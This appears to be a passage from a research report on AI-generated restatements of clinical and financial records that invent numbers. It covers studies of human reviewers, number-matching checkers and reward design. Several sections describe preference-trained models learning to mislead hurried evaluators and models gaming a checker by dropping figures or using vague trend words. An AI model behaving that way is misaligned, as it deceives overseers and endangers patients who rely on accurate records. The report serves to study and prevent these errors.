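Style can affect how many errors people report. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models, including Llama 2 13B Chat, summarize news articles, write product descriptions from specifications and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 texts, another scored their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

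| Hidden instruction | Misstates the request: crowdworkers | Misstates the request: researchers | Factually wrong: crowdworkers | Factually wrong: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The request included the article or specification, so misstating it is close to being unfaithful to a record. Crowdworkers reported less than a third as many of these errors in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones, while the researchers found somewhat more in the assertive texts. The researchers' percentages match 7 of 48 cautious texts and 11 of 57 assertive ones. These counts are small, so the true rate may not have risen, but nothing suggests that it fell along with the crowdworkers' reports.

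These percentages don't measure how many errors a single reader notices. Hosking and colleagues combined several crowdworkers' answers by majority, so an error that only one worker spotted would usually not count. The researchers who supplied the comparison were also testing their own hypothesis.

Crowdworkers tended to give assertive texts higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68), although good texts may simply sound more assertive. In a separate analysis of 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score far more than a factual error or a misstatement of the request. If reviewers treat "the earlier rate is not in the record" as a partial refusal, they could mark down texts that avoid inventing numbers. The comparison is loose, however, because the refusals in the experiment were failures to do the task.

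The experiment also produced what Hosking and colleagues call preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. Llama 2 wrote more assertively than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Developers trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning on human preferences and Command by fine-tuning on preference scores, but the models differed in many other ways.

Professional readers can also trust polished text too much. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in which acute care doctors were willing to act on fabricated research abstracts. Their task was harder than checking a restatement against a record, because there was no real study to compare the abstracts with.

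### Approval before and after preference training

Testing directly whether preference training makes errors more convincing requires comparing the same model before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for two small models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older method of preference training, which trains a reward model first.

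For the main task, they had Llama-2-7B choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained it separately with two reward models. One was trained on how people with no time limit judged similar arguments, and the other on users' comparisons of two models' answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website.

The researchers then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator had three minutes to read the question, the passage and the model's argument, and decide which answer was correct. They earned twice as much for a correct decision and did not know whether an argument came from before or after training. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program written by Deepseek-Coder-7B. During training, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, which represented the few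 simple tests that people tend to write.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

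Training barely improved the models' accuracy. To compare approval of wrong outputs fairly, the researchers used only questions and programs that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators used the full three minutes per question in both conditions, so the trained model did not win their approval by making them hurry.

The evaluators had the source beside the text, but not enough time to read it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before training, the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After training on judgements of arguments, they were wrong more than half the time. The results therefore apply better to a hurried check of a long hospital stay or annual report than to a careful comparison with a four-line record.

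Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

In one printed example, figures helped persuade an evaluator to approve a wrong answer about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. Before training, the model argued for the wrong answer in general terms. After training, it supported the same answer with a long quotation, according to which open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy and $16 billion to the US economy. The evaluator explained that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

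Some of these statistics appear to be real, although Wen and colleagues describe them as fabricated. The figures for the UK and the US closely match a passage in Peter Suber's 2012 book *Open Access*, which may be the text the question was about. The quotation's figure for Australia, a gain of $25.8 million a year, may be invented. If so, the evaluator was persuaded by a quotation that combined an invented number with real ones that did not support the answer.

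Neither this experiment nor the one on assertive writing used clinical or financial records, varied the number of figures in a text, or measured how often people noticed a wrong number. The open-access example shows that figures can persuade, but not how often reviewers reward them.

### How often must reviewers notice?

Reviewers don't need to catch every invented figure for preference training to discourage them. Consider two restatements that differ only in an invented "from 60%". Suppose that reviewers who notice the invention always choose the other version, which shows numerical restraint, and that the rest choose by taste. The share of pairs in which they choose the restrained version is

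$$P = d + (1-d)(1-q)$$

- $d$ is the chance that a reviewer notices the invented value.
- $q$ is the chance that a reviewer who doesn't notice it prefers the version that contains it.

The labels favour restraint on average if $P$ is above one half, which requires

$$d > 1-\frac{1}{2q}.$$

If reviewers who miss the invention have no preference for figures, $q$ is 0.5 and any detection is enough. If those who miss it choose the more specific version 70% of the time, reviewers overall must catch more than 29% of the inventions. Even if those who miss it always choose the more specific version, catching more than half is enough.

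The detection rates from the discharge trial fall on both sides of the 29% threshold. If $q$ were 0.7, reviewers who noticed 27% of invented values, the detection rate for wrong abbreviations, would choose the restrained version in 49% of pairs, so training would slightly favour invention. If they noticed 82%, the rate for unsupported additions, they would choose it in 87% of pairs.

Real pairs usually differ in other ways too. A reviewer may notice the invented value but still prefer the text that contains it because the other one omits a drug. This raises the detection rate needed and is another reason to build pairs that differ only in the error.

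### Careful reviewers with the record at hand

Reviewers can catch an unsupported trend even when it contains no number. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, includes a summary that mentions a decision to increase diabetes medication "due to worsening control". A clinician checked the full record and found that the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose of metformin. Nobody had yet repeated the HbA1c test, so the record contained no evidence that control was worsening.

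Judgements like this could supply the comparison with the record that the DPO loss lacks, but one success doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors. Clinicians reported 11 inaccuracies or similar errors in the AI-written summaries, a count that excludes any errors they all missed.

Some experts mark summaries down heavily for wrong dates. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons made 150 pairwise comparisons of summaries. They gave the lowest correctness score 17 times and the second-lowest 18 times. Of these 35 low scores, 26 went to cases that at first seemed to have errors in the number of days since surgery. It is unclear from the paper whether all of these were real errors. If some of the dates were right, the surgeons penalized supported numbers, and preference pairs based on their scores would also penalize them.

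Everyday editing could provide a more specific signal. Clinicians often change drug doses and test details in AI drafts, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, and some of these changes may correct errors. A draft with a wrong dose and the same draft with the right one would make a useful preference pair. But clinicians also add facts from memory, as Jeong and colleagues found, so developers would have to check each edit against the record before training on it.

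Asking reviewers to look for particular errors probably works better than asking which text they prefer. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries of 100 hospital stays and found that reviewers liked both kinds equally, although the model's were more likely to contain errors. The errors had low potential for harm, so the reviewers may have reasonably judged that other qualities mattered more. Training a model on their preferences would still do little to reduce those errors.

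Text that doctors had removed could even raise a draft's completeness rating. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes with and without an AI draft. Their AI-assisted notes scored higher for correctness than their unaided notes (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5), but the unedited drafts scored higher for completeness than the versions the doctors had edited (4.34 against 4.23). The doctors may have cut correct but unnecessary details, or they may have removed errors. In either case, developers who preferred the more complete text would reject the edited version.

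Approval and accuracy can also rise together, so high approval is not in itself a sign of hidden errors. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that doctors approved 92% of AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. The AI-generated summaries were also rated more accurate and were less likely to contain potentially harmful mistakes or omissions.

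### Which kinds of hiding have direct evidence?

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is direct evidence that approval can rise without errors falling, but it covers question answering and programming. Only one DPO study on clinical text, the one on hospital summaries, had clinicians both rate quality and count errors. In that study, the total number of errors fell as the ratings rose.

The evidence that training makes wrong text more convincing also comes from question-answering and programming tasks. A similar effect is reasonable to expect for restated records when reviewers lack the time to check them. Its size could be very different, though, because matching one oxygen setting with a chart is much easier than judging an argument about a long passage.

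The idea that human review pushes errors into less visible forms is an inference. In the discharge trial, doctors removed most unsupported additions and left most wrong expansions, but nobody trained a model on their edits. If a developer did, the model would learn from the signed documents to avoid unsupported additions much more consistently than to expand abbreviations correctly. Whether invented earlier values became rarer or persisted would depend on whether busy doctors tended to remove them like unsupported additions or leave them like wrong expansions.

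## Automatic checks: matching each number to its source

A program can compare every number in a restatement with the record, which a busy reviewer rarely has time to do. Most common automatic scores measure other things, such as shared words, and barely change when a restatement includes an invented earlier value. Programs that match each claim to a particular entry in the record work better, especially when the record is already a table. Having code insert the numbers, so that the model never generates them, can be more effective still.

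### Scores that barely react

This constructed note has 40 words, counting each item between spaces as one word:

> Patient remains intubated and sedated. FiO2 weaned to 50% this afternoon, PEEP 8 cmH2O, oxygen saturation 96%. Heart rate 88, blood pressure 118/64. Urine output 60 mL over the last hour. Family visited at four and spoke with the surgeon.

If the note also serves as the reference text, an exact copy scores 1.000 on ROUGE-1 and BLEU, two of the overlap scores from the ventilator study. Small edits have these effects:

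| Edit to the copy | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "weaned from 60% to 50%" | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| "talked to the surgeon" in place of "spoke with the surgeon" | 0.950 | 0.915 |
| Heart rate and urine output exchanged (60 and 88 mL) | 1.000 | 0.877 |

ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that reappear, so an added number can't lower it. A variant that also penalizes extra words gives the invented history a score of 0.976, still higher than the score for the harmless rewording. BLEU falls by about the same amount for both.

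Embeddings don't solve the problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and software treats two texts as similar if their embeddings are close. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on matching a question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", to one of two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. This task requires comparing numbers, so it is harder than noticing an added one. Still, embeddings that barely separate 20% from 5% are unlikely to change much because of two extra words in a 42-word note.

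### Detectors and model judges

Many hallucination detectors designed to compare a summary with its source also perform poorly. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, tested such detectors on notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. They removed selected facts from the transcripts and left the notes unchanged, so they knew how many facts in each note were no longer supported. They also collected notes written by four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, in which medical scribes had marked the errors the models had made. The table shows the correlation, from 0 to 1, between several scores and the number of errors.

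| Method | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| AlignScore, which tests whether the source implies each sentence | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| FENICE, which combines several methods | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A model asked to count the unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| A model that lists the facts in both texts, then matches them | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Listing and matching facts worked much better on natural errors than most of the alternatives, but its correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation. The table may overstate how well the weak methods did, because BN and colleagues ignored the sign of each correlation, so a score that improved as errors increased would look as good as one that worsened. They did not report results for numbers separately.

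Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose an index with a separate score for quantities. The score allows for rounding and arithmetic, and is meant to penalize numbers found in neither the source nor a human-written reference summary. However, such numbers barely lower the score under the printed formula. If the source, reference and restatement all contain the seven measurements in the 40-word note, the quantity score is 0.503. Adding an unmatched 60% lowers it only to 0.494. The program might even match the 60% with the 60 mL of urine, since its rules seem to allow this.

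The formula can't give a score above 0.644, yet one of the paper's examples has a quantity score of 0.95, so the team may have used a different formula. Across 16 summarization systems, the quantity score correlated at 0.39 with people's average ratings of overall quality, but only at 0.07 with their ratings of factual consistency. Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't check a number derived from a word such as "doubled".

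Asking a strong model to look for errors can produce many false alarms. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) took financial statements from 43 large US companies and altered one number at a time. Fourteen models judged 43 clean statements and 62 with an error. Seven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every statement, and two more flagged 41 of the 43 clean ones. A model that flags everything catches every error and is right 59% of the time, so neither figure shows that it can tell altered statements from clean ones.

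Most of these false alarms probably came from missing information. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The sum was correct, but the simplified statement left out other current assets. The prompt encouraged this mistake by listing such sums as checks to perform, so a better prompt might make it less common.

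Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, classified all 105 statements correctly, but some altered numbers were easy to spot from their format, such as $534.66 million in a statement of whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered numbers, the model found 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms. A program with 15 fixed accounting rules also raised no false alarms but found only 53% of the errors in the full collection. With 30 rules, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

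These judges had to find contradictions within a document. A judge that is given the source has an easier task, but it can still accept a number that the source reports for something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 numerical claims from AI-written papers, each with the three result entries that matched it best. The model recognized 95% of the supported claims, but accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that belonged to a different result.

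Checking facts separately can miss a reversed trend. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that turned a decrease in a drug trial into an increase. FActScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one, gave the false report a perfect 1.00 because the numbers were in the source. It gave 0.00 to a correct report of an increase from 2.77 to 5.76.

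### A matching procedure

A checker for restatements needs to compare the parts of a claim together. The following procedure combines rules from several systems:

1. Extract each claim's quantity, value, unit, time and direction. Include claims without a value, such as "continued to improve".
2. Find an entry in the record for the same quantity, person and time. If there is none, treat the claim as unmatched, even if its digits appear elsewhere.
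3. Convert both values to the same unit and scale.
4. Compare them at the coarser of their two precisions.
5. Recompute any difference, total or percentage from the matched entries.
6. Accept "from X to Y" only if the record has a dated value for both, or has one of them and the size of the change.

A claim with a trend word but no value also needs a stated rule for the smallest change that counts.

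Step 1 usually requires a language model, which can itself misread or invent a number. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a safeguard for checking scientific papers. Two extractors must each quote at least eight consecutive words containing the number, and a program keeps only the claims on which they agree. Another model then receives the quoted passage but not the extracted number, and identifies the number in the passage.

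For step 2, *VeriFin* (2026) uses a program that matches nothing if a company filing has no value for the required period and unit. Catching an invented earlier value requires this strictness. *LOOMSUM* (2026) similarly tells model judges not to accept a number merely because it appears somewhere in the evidence. Code can handle step 5. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), a model turns each statement about a table into a short Python program, which the software runs on the original table.

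The precision rule in step 4 comes from FAITH, the test with hidden numbers from annual reports. Zhang and colleagues count two values $a$ and $b$ as equal if

$$\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{a}{p}\right)=\operatorname{round}\left(\frac{b}{p}\right),\qquad p=\max(p_a,p_b).$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the place values of each number's last non-zero digit. The place value is 10 for 1,840 mL and 100 for 1.8 litres (1,800 mL). Dividing both volumes in mL by 100 and rounding gives 18, so they match.

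The rule suits revenue in billions but is too loose for medicine. The last non-zero digit of 10 is in the tens place, so a restated dose of 10 mg/h would match a recorded 14 mg/h. The rule also accepts "1,840 mL" when the record has only "1.8 litres", although the extra digit is invented. A clinical checker should require doses to match exactly and accept rounding elsewhere only when the restatement is less precise than the record.

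### What gets through

In this constructed example, the record has five entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Creatinine 168 µmol/L; heart rate 88 beats/min |
| 14:00 | Creatinine 140 µmol/L; positive end-expiratory pressure 8 cmH2O; FiO2 weaned to 50% |

A checker that follows the procedure would treat claims in a restatement as follows:

| Claim | What the record offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
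| "Creatinine fell 17%, from 168 to 140 µmol/L" | Two dated values; 28 ÷ 168 = 16.7% | Accepted |
| "FiO2 came down from 60% to 50%" | One value, and no size for the change | 60% rejected |
| "Systolic pressure was 88" | No systolic pressure | Rejected |
| "Inspiratory pressure was 8 cmH2O" | A different pressure of 8 cmH2O | Depends on how the program compares names |
| "Oxygenation continued to improve" | No series of oxygen measurements | Missed if the program extracts only numbers |

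The inspiratory pressure error is the same kind as the one in the ventilator note. The value and unit are right, but the name is wrong and shares a word with the correct one. In Agand (2026), *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, a program accepts the name of a financial measure if at least 30% of its main words occur in the source passage. That rule catches made-up names, but here it would accept "inspiratory pressure" because one of the two words is present. It would also accept a real name attached to the wrong number whenever both occurred in the same passage.

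Comparing quantities and their units can catch cruder errors. In an example from *AgenticSum* (2026), a patient was well "until 10 days ago", and the summary calls him a "10-year-old male". A search for the digits alone would miss this error because 10 appears in the source.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a program that only searched for each value, ignoring the surrounding words, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Their full checker also compares the words around a claim with the label of the matching result. It then repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, called decoys, and accepts the claim only if the claimed value fits better than all of them. For example, the value 0.1000 occurred 24 times in one agent's files, but the best match was a software setting, so the checker did not accept it as a result.

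Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 claims that the checker accepted to be supported, but they also found support for 80 of the 126 claims it did not accept. Unmatched claims therefore need review rather than automatic deletion. The checker skips whole numbers because most of those in research papers are counts, indices or years, but this means it would also skip most vital signs in a nursing note.

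### Letting code write the numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that a model attach an identifier to each number as it writes. The identifier points to a source entry, such as the 5.7% recorded for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. When the software displays the text, it compares the number with the entry and marks it as verified only if they agree. The data provider or developer decides what counts as agreement, for example exact equality for drug doses or rounding to one decimal for growth rates.

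Under this scheme, the 60% in an invented oxygen history would have no valid entry, so it could not receive the mark. It could still appear in the text, and readers may overlook a missing mark, especially if the model often omits identifiers. The software also compares only the number, so if a sentence about Vietnam's growth cited the Philippine entry, the 5.7% would be marked as verified. Solatorio proves that the software follows its matching rules but does not measure how much the marks help readers.

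Fan, Li and colleagues give the model less freedom. Their code first builds a list of claims from completed statistical results, fixing each claim's source, numbers, direction and allowed strength of wording. The code then prints the numbers and directions, and the model writes only the connecting sentences. They tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. A human audit of clinical-trial reports counted reversed directions, excluding reports whose direction was unclear. The times are medians for longer brain-imaging reports written with DeepSeek.

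| Method | Reversed direction | Time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes freely | 14 of 117 (12.0%) | 112 s |
| Model drafts, then checks and rewrites | 11 of 109 (10.1%) | 295 s |
| Code fills a template with values the model selects | 17 of 119 (14.3%) | 124 s |
| Code fixes the claims before writing | 0 of 116 | 77 s |

The template method had the most reversals, so having code print the numbers is not enough if the model still chooses them. Fixing the claims first was also the fastest method and used the fewest tokens. In the researchers' own review of trial reports, about 5.9% of freely written reports and 2.5% of template reports contained a harmful invented result, while none of the reports with fixed claims did.

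The zero reversals are unsurprising, because the code received the correct direction and copied it. The reports also covered only 30 trials, each written up four times per method, and every trial had a clear increase or decrease. The times exclude the work of defining claim types and rules for a new field. Even so, the comparison suggests that, for records that are already structured, preventing errors can take less time than repairing them. The fixed-claim reports had the lowest FActScore, 0.552 compared with 0.835 for free writing, so a developer who trusted that score would have rejected the method.

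Code should also calculate changes over time. In Agand's system for financial questions, the model writes a short program that calculates with values from a table of extracted facts, and the reported hallucination rate is 1.2%. The software can also store wording without a number. For example, if a contract sets interest at a benchmark rate plus 2.25%, it leaves the value empty so that later calculations can't treat 2.25% as the full rate.

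The same method could handle an earlier ventilator setting. The entry would hold the current FiO2 of 50%, a downward direction and an earlier value marked "not recorded". Code could print "FiO2 weaned to 50% (earlier setting not recorded)" or leave out the note in parentheses. To stop the model from adding "from 60%" in its own sentences, the software could reject any digits in them, but it would also have to catch words such as "halved".

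All of this depends on an accurate list of facts. Hospital charts often store ventilator settings as separate entries, but nursing notes are free text, so a model may have to extract the facts first. If the model labels a pressure of 7.5 with the wrong name, code will print the error, and a checker that uses the same list won't catch it.

### Using a checker in training

The DPO loss does not compare each output with the record, but a checker could. For each record, a developer could generate several restatements, count the unsupported claims in each, and mark the one with the fewest as preferred. Seethakantha and colleagues used a similar idea when they built pairs from detected errors. For invented earlier values, it would be cleaner to delete the invented phrase, such as "from 60%", and mark the shortened version as preferred, so that the two texts differ only in that phrase.

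The labels need care because the checker makes mistakes. Of the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker did not accept, 63% were correct, so a developer who treated them all as errors would have penalized mostly correct numbers. Planting known errors in good restatements avoids this problem. Agand trained a small error detector this way, using 10,000 examples made by inserting errors into correct financial records. But planted errors may not resemble natural ones, as FENICE's drop from 0.45 to 0.10 suggests.

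A checker can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, which Katwe and colleagues suggest as future work for their index. But a model could then earn a perfect score by leaving numbers out, and existing detectors already reward omission. In one of Katwe and colleagues' examples, a summary of a bank's results gives revenue and interest income but omits $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans. MiniCheck, a detector that tests whether the source supports each sentence, gives the summary a perfect score of 1.0.

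A reward can discourage this by also counting how much of the record survives:

$$r=\frac{m}{n}-c\,u$$

- $n$ is the number of recorded values that the restatement should include.
- $m$ is how many of them it gives correctly.
- $u$ is the number of unsupported claims.
- $c$ is the penalty for each one.

With ten required values and a penalty of 0.5, the reward ranks these outputs differently from the share of supported numbers:

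| Restatement | Share of numbers supported | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten values | 100% | 1.0 |
| All ten, plus an invented earlier value | 91% | 0.5 |
| One value | 100% | 0.1 |
| No numbers | No numbers to score | 0 |

The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the model is unsure about one of the required values and has a chance $p$ of getting it right. Including it adds 0.1 if it is right and costs $c$ if it is wrong, so including it pays only if

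$$p>\frac{c}{0.1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 0.5, the model should include a value only if its confidence is above 83%. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is 50%. An invented earlier value isn't among the required values and can't earn credit, so even the smaller penalty is enough to make leaving it out the better choice. A very large penalty would mainly suppress recorded numbers that are difficult for the model.

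The formula works only for claims that the checker can detect. If the checker extracts only numbers, a model can replace "from 60% to 50%" with "continued to improve" without penalty, even when the record contains only one measurement. A developer who uses a checker in training therefore needs a separate test, preferably one in which people compare a sample of outputs with the record and mark unsupported trends as well as unsupported numbers.
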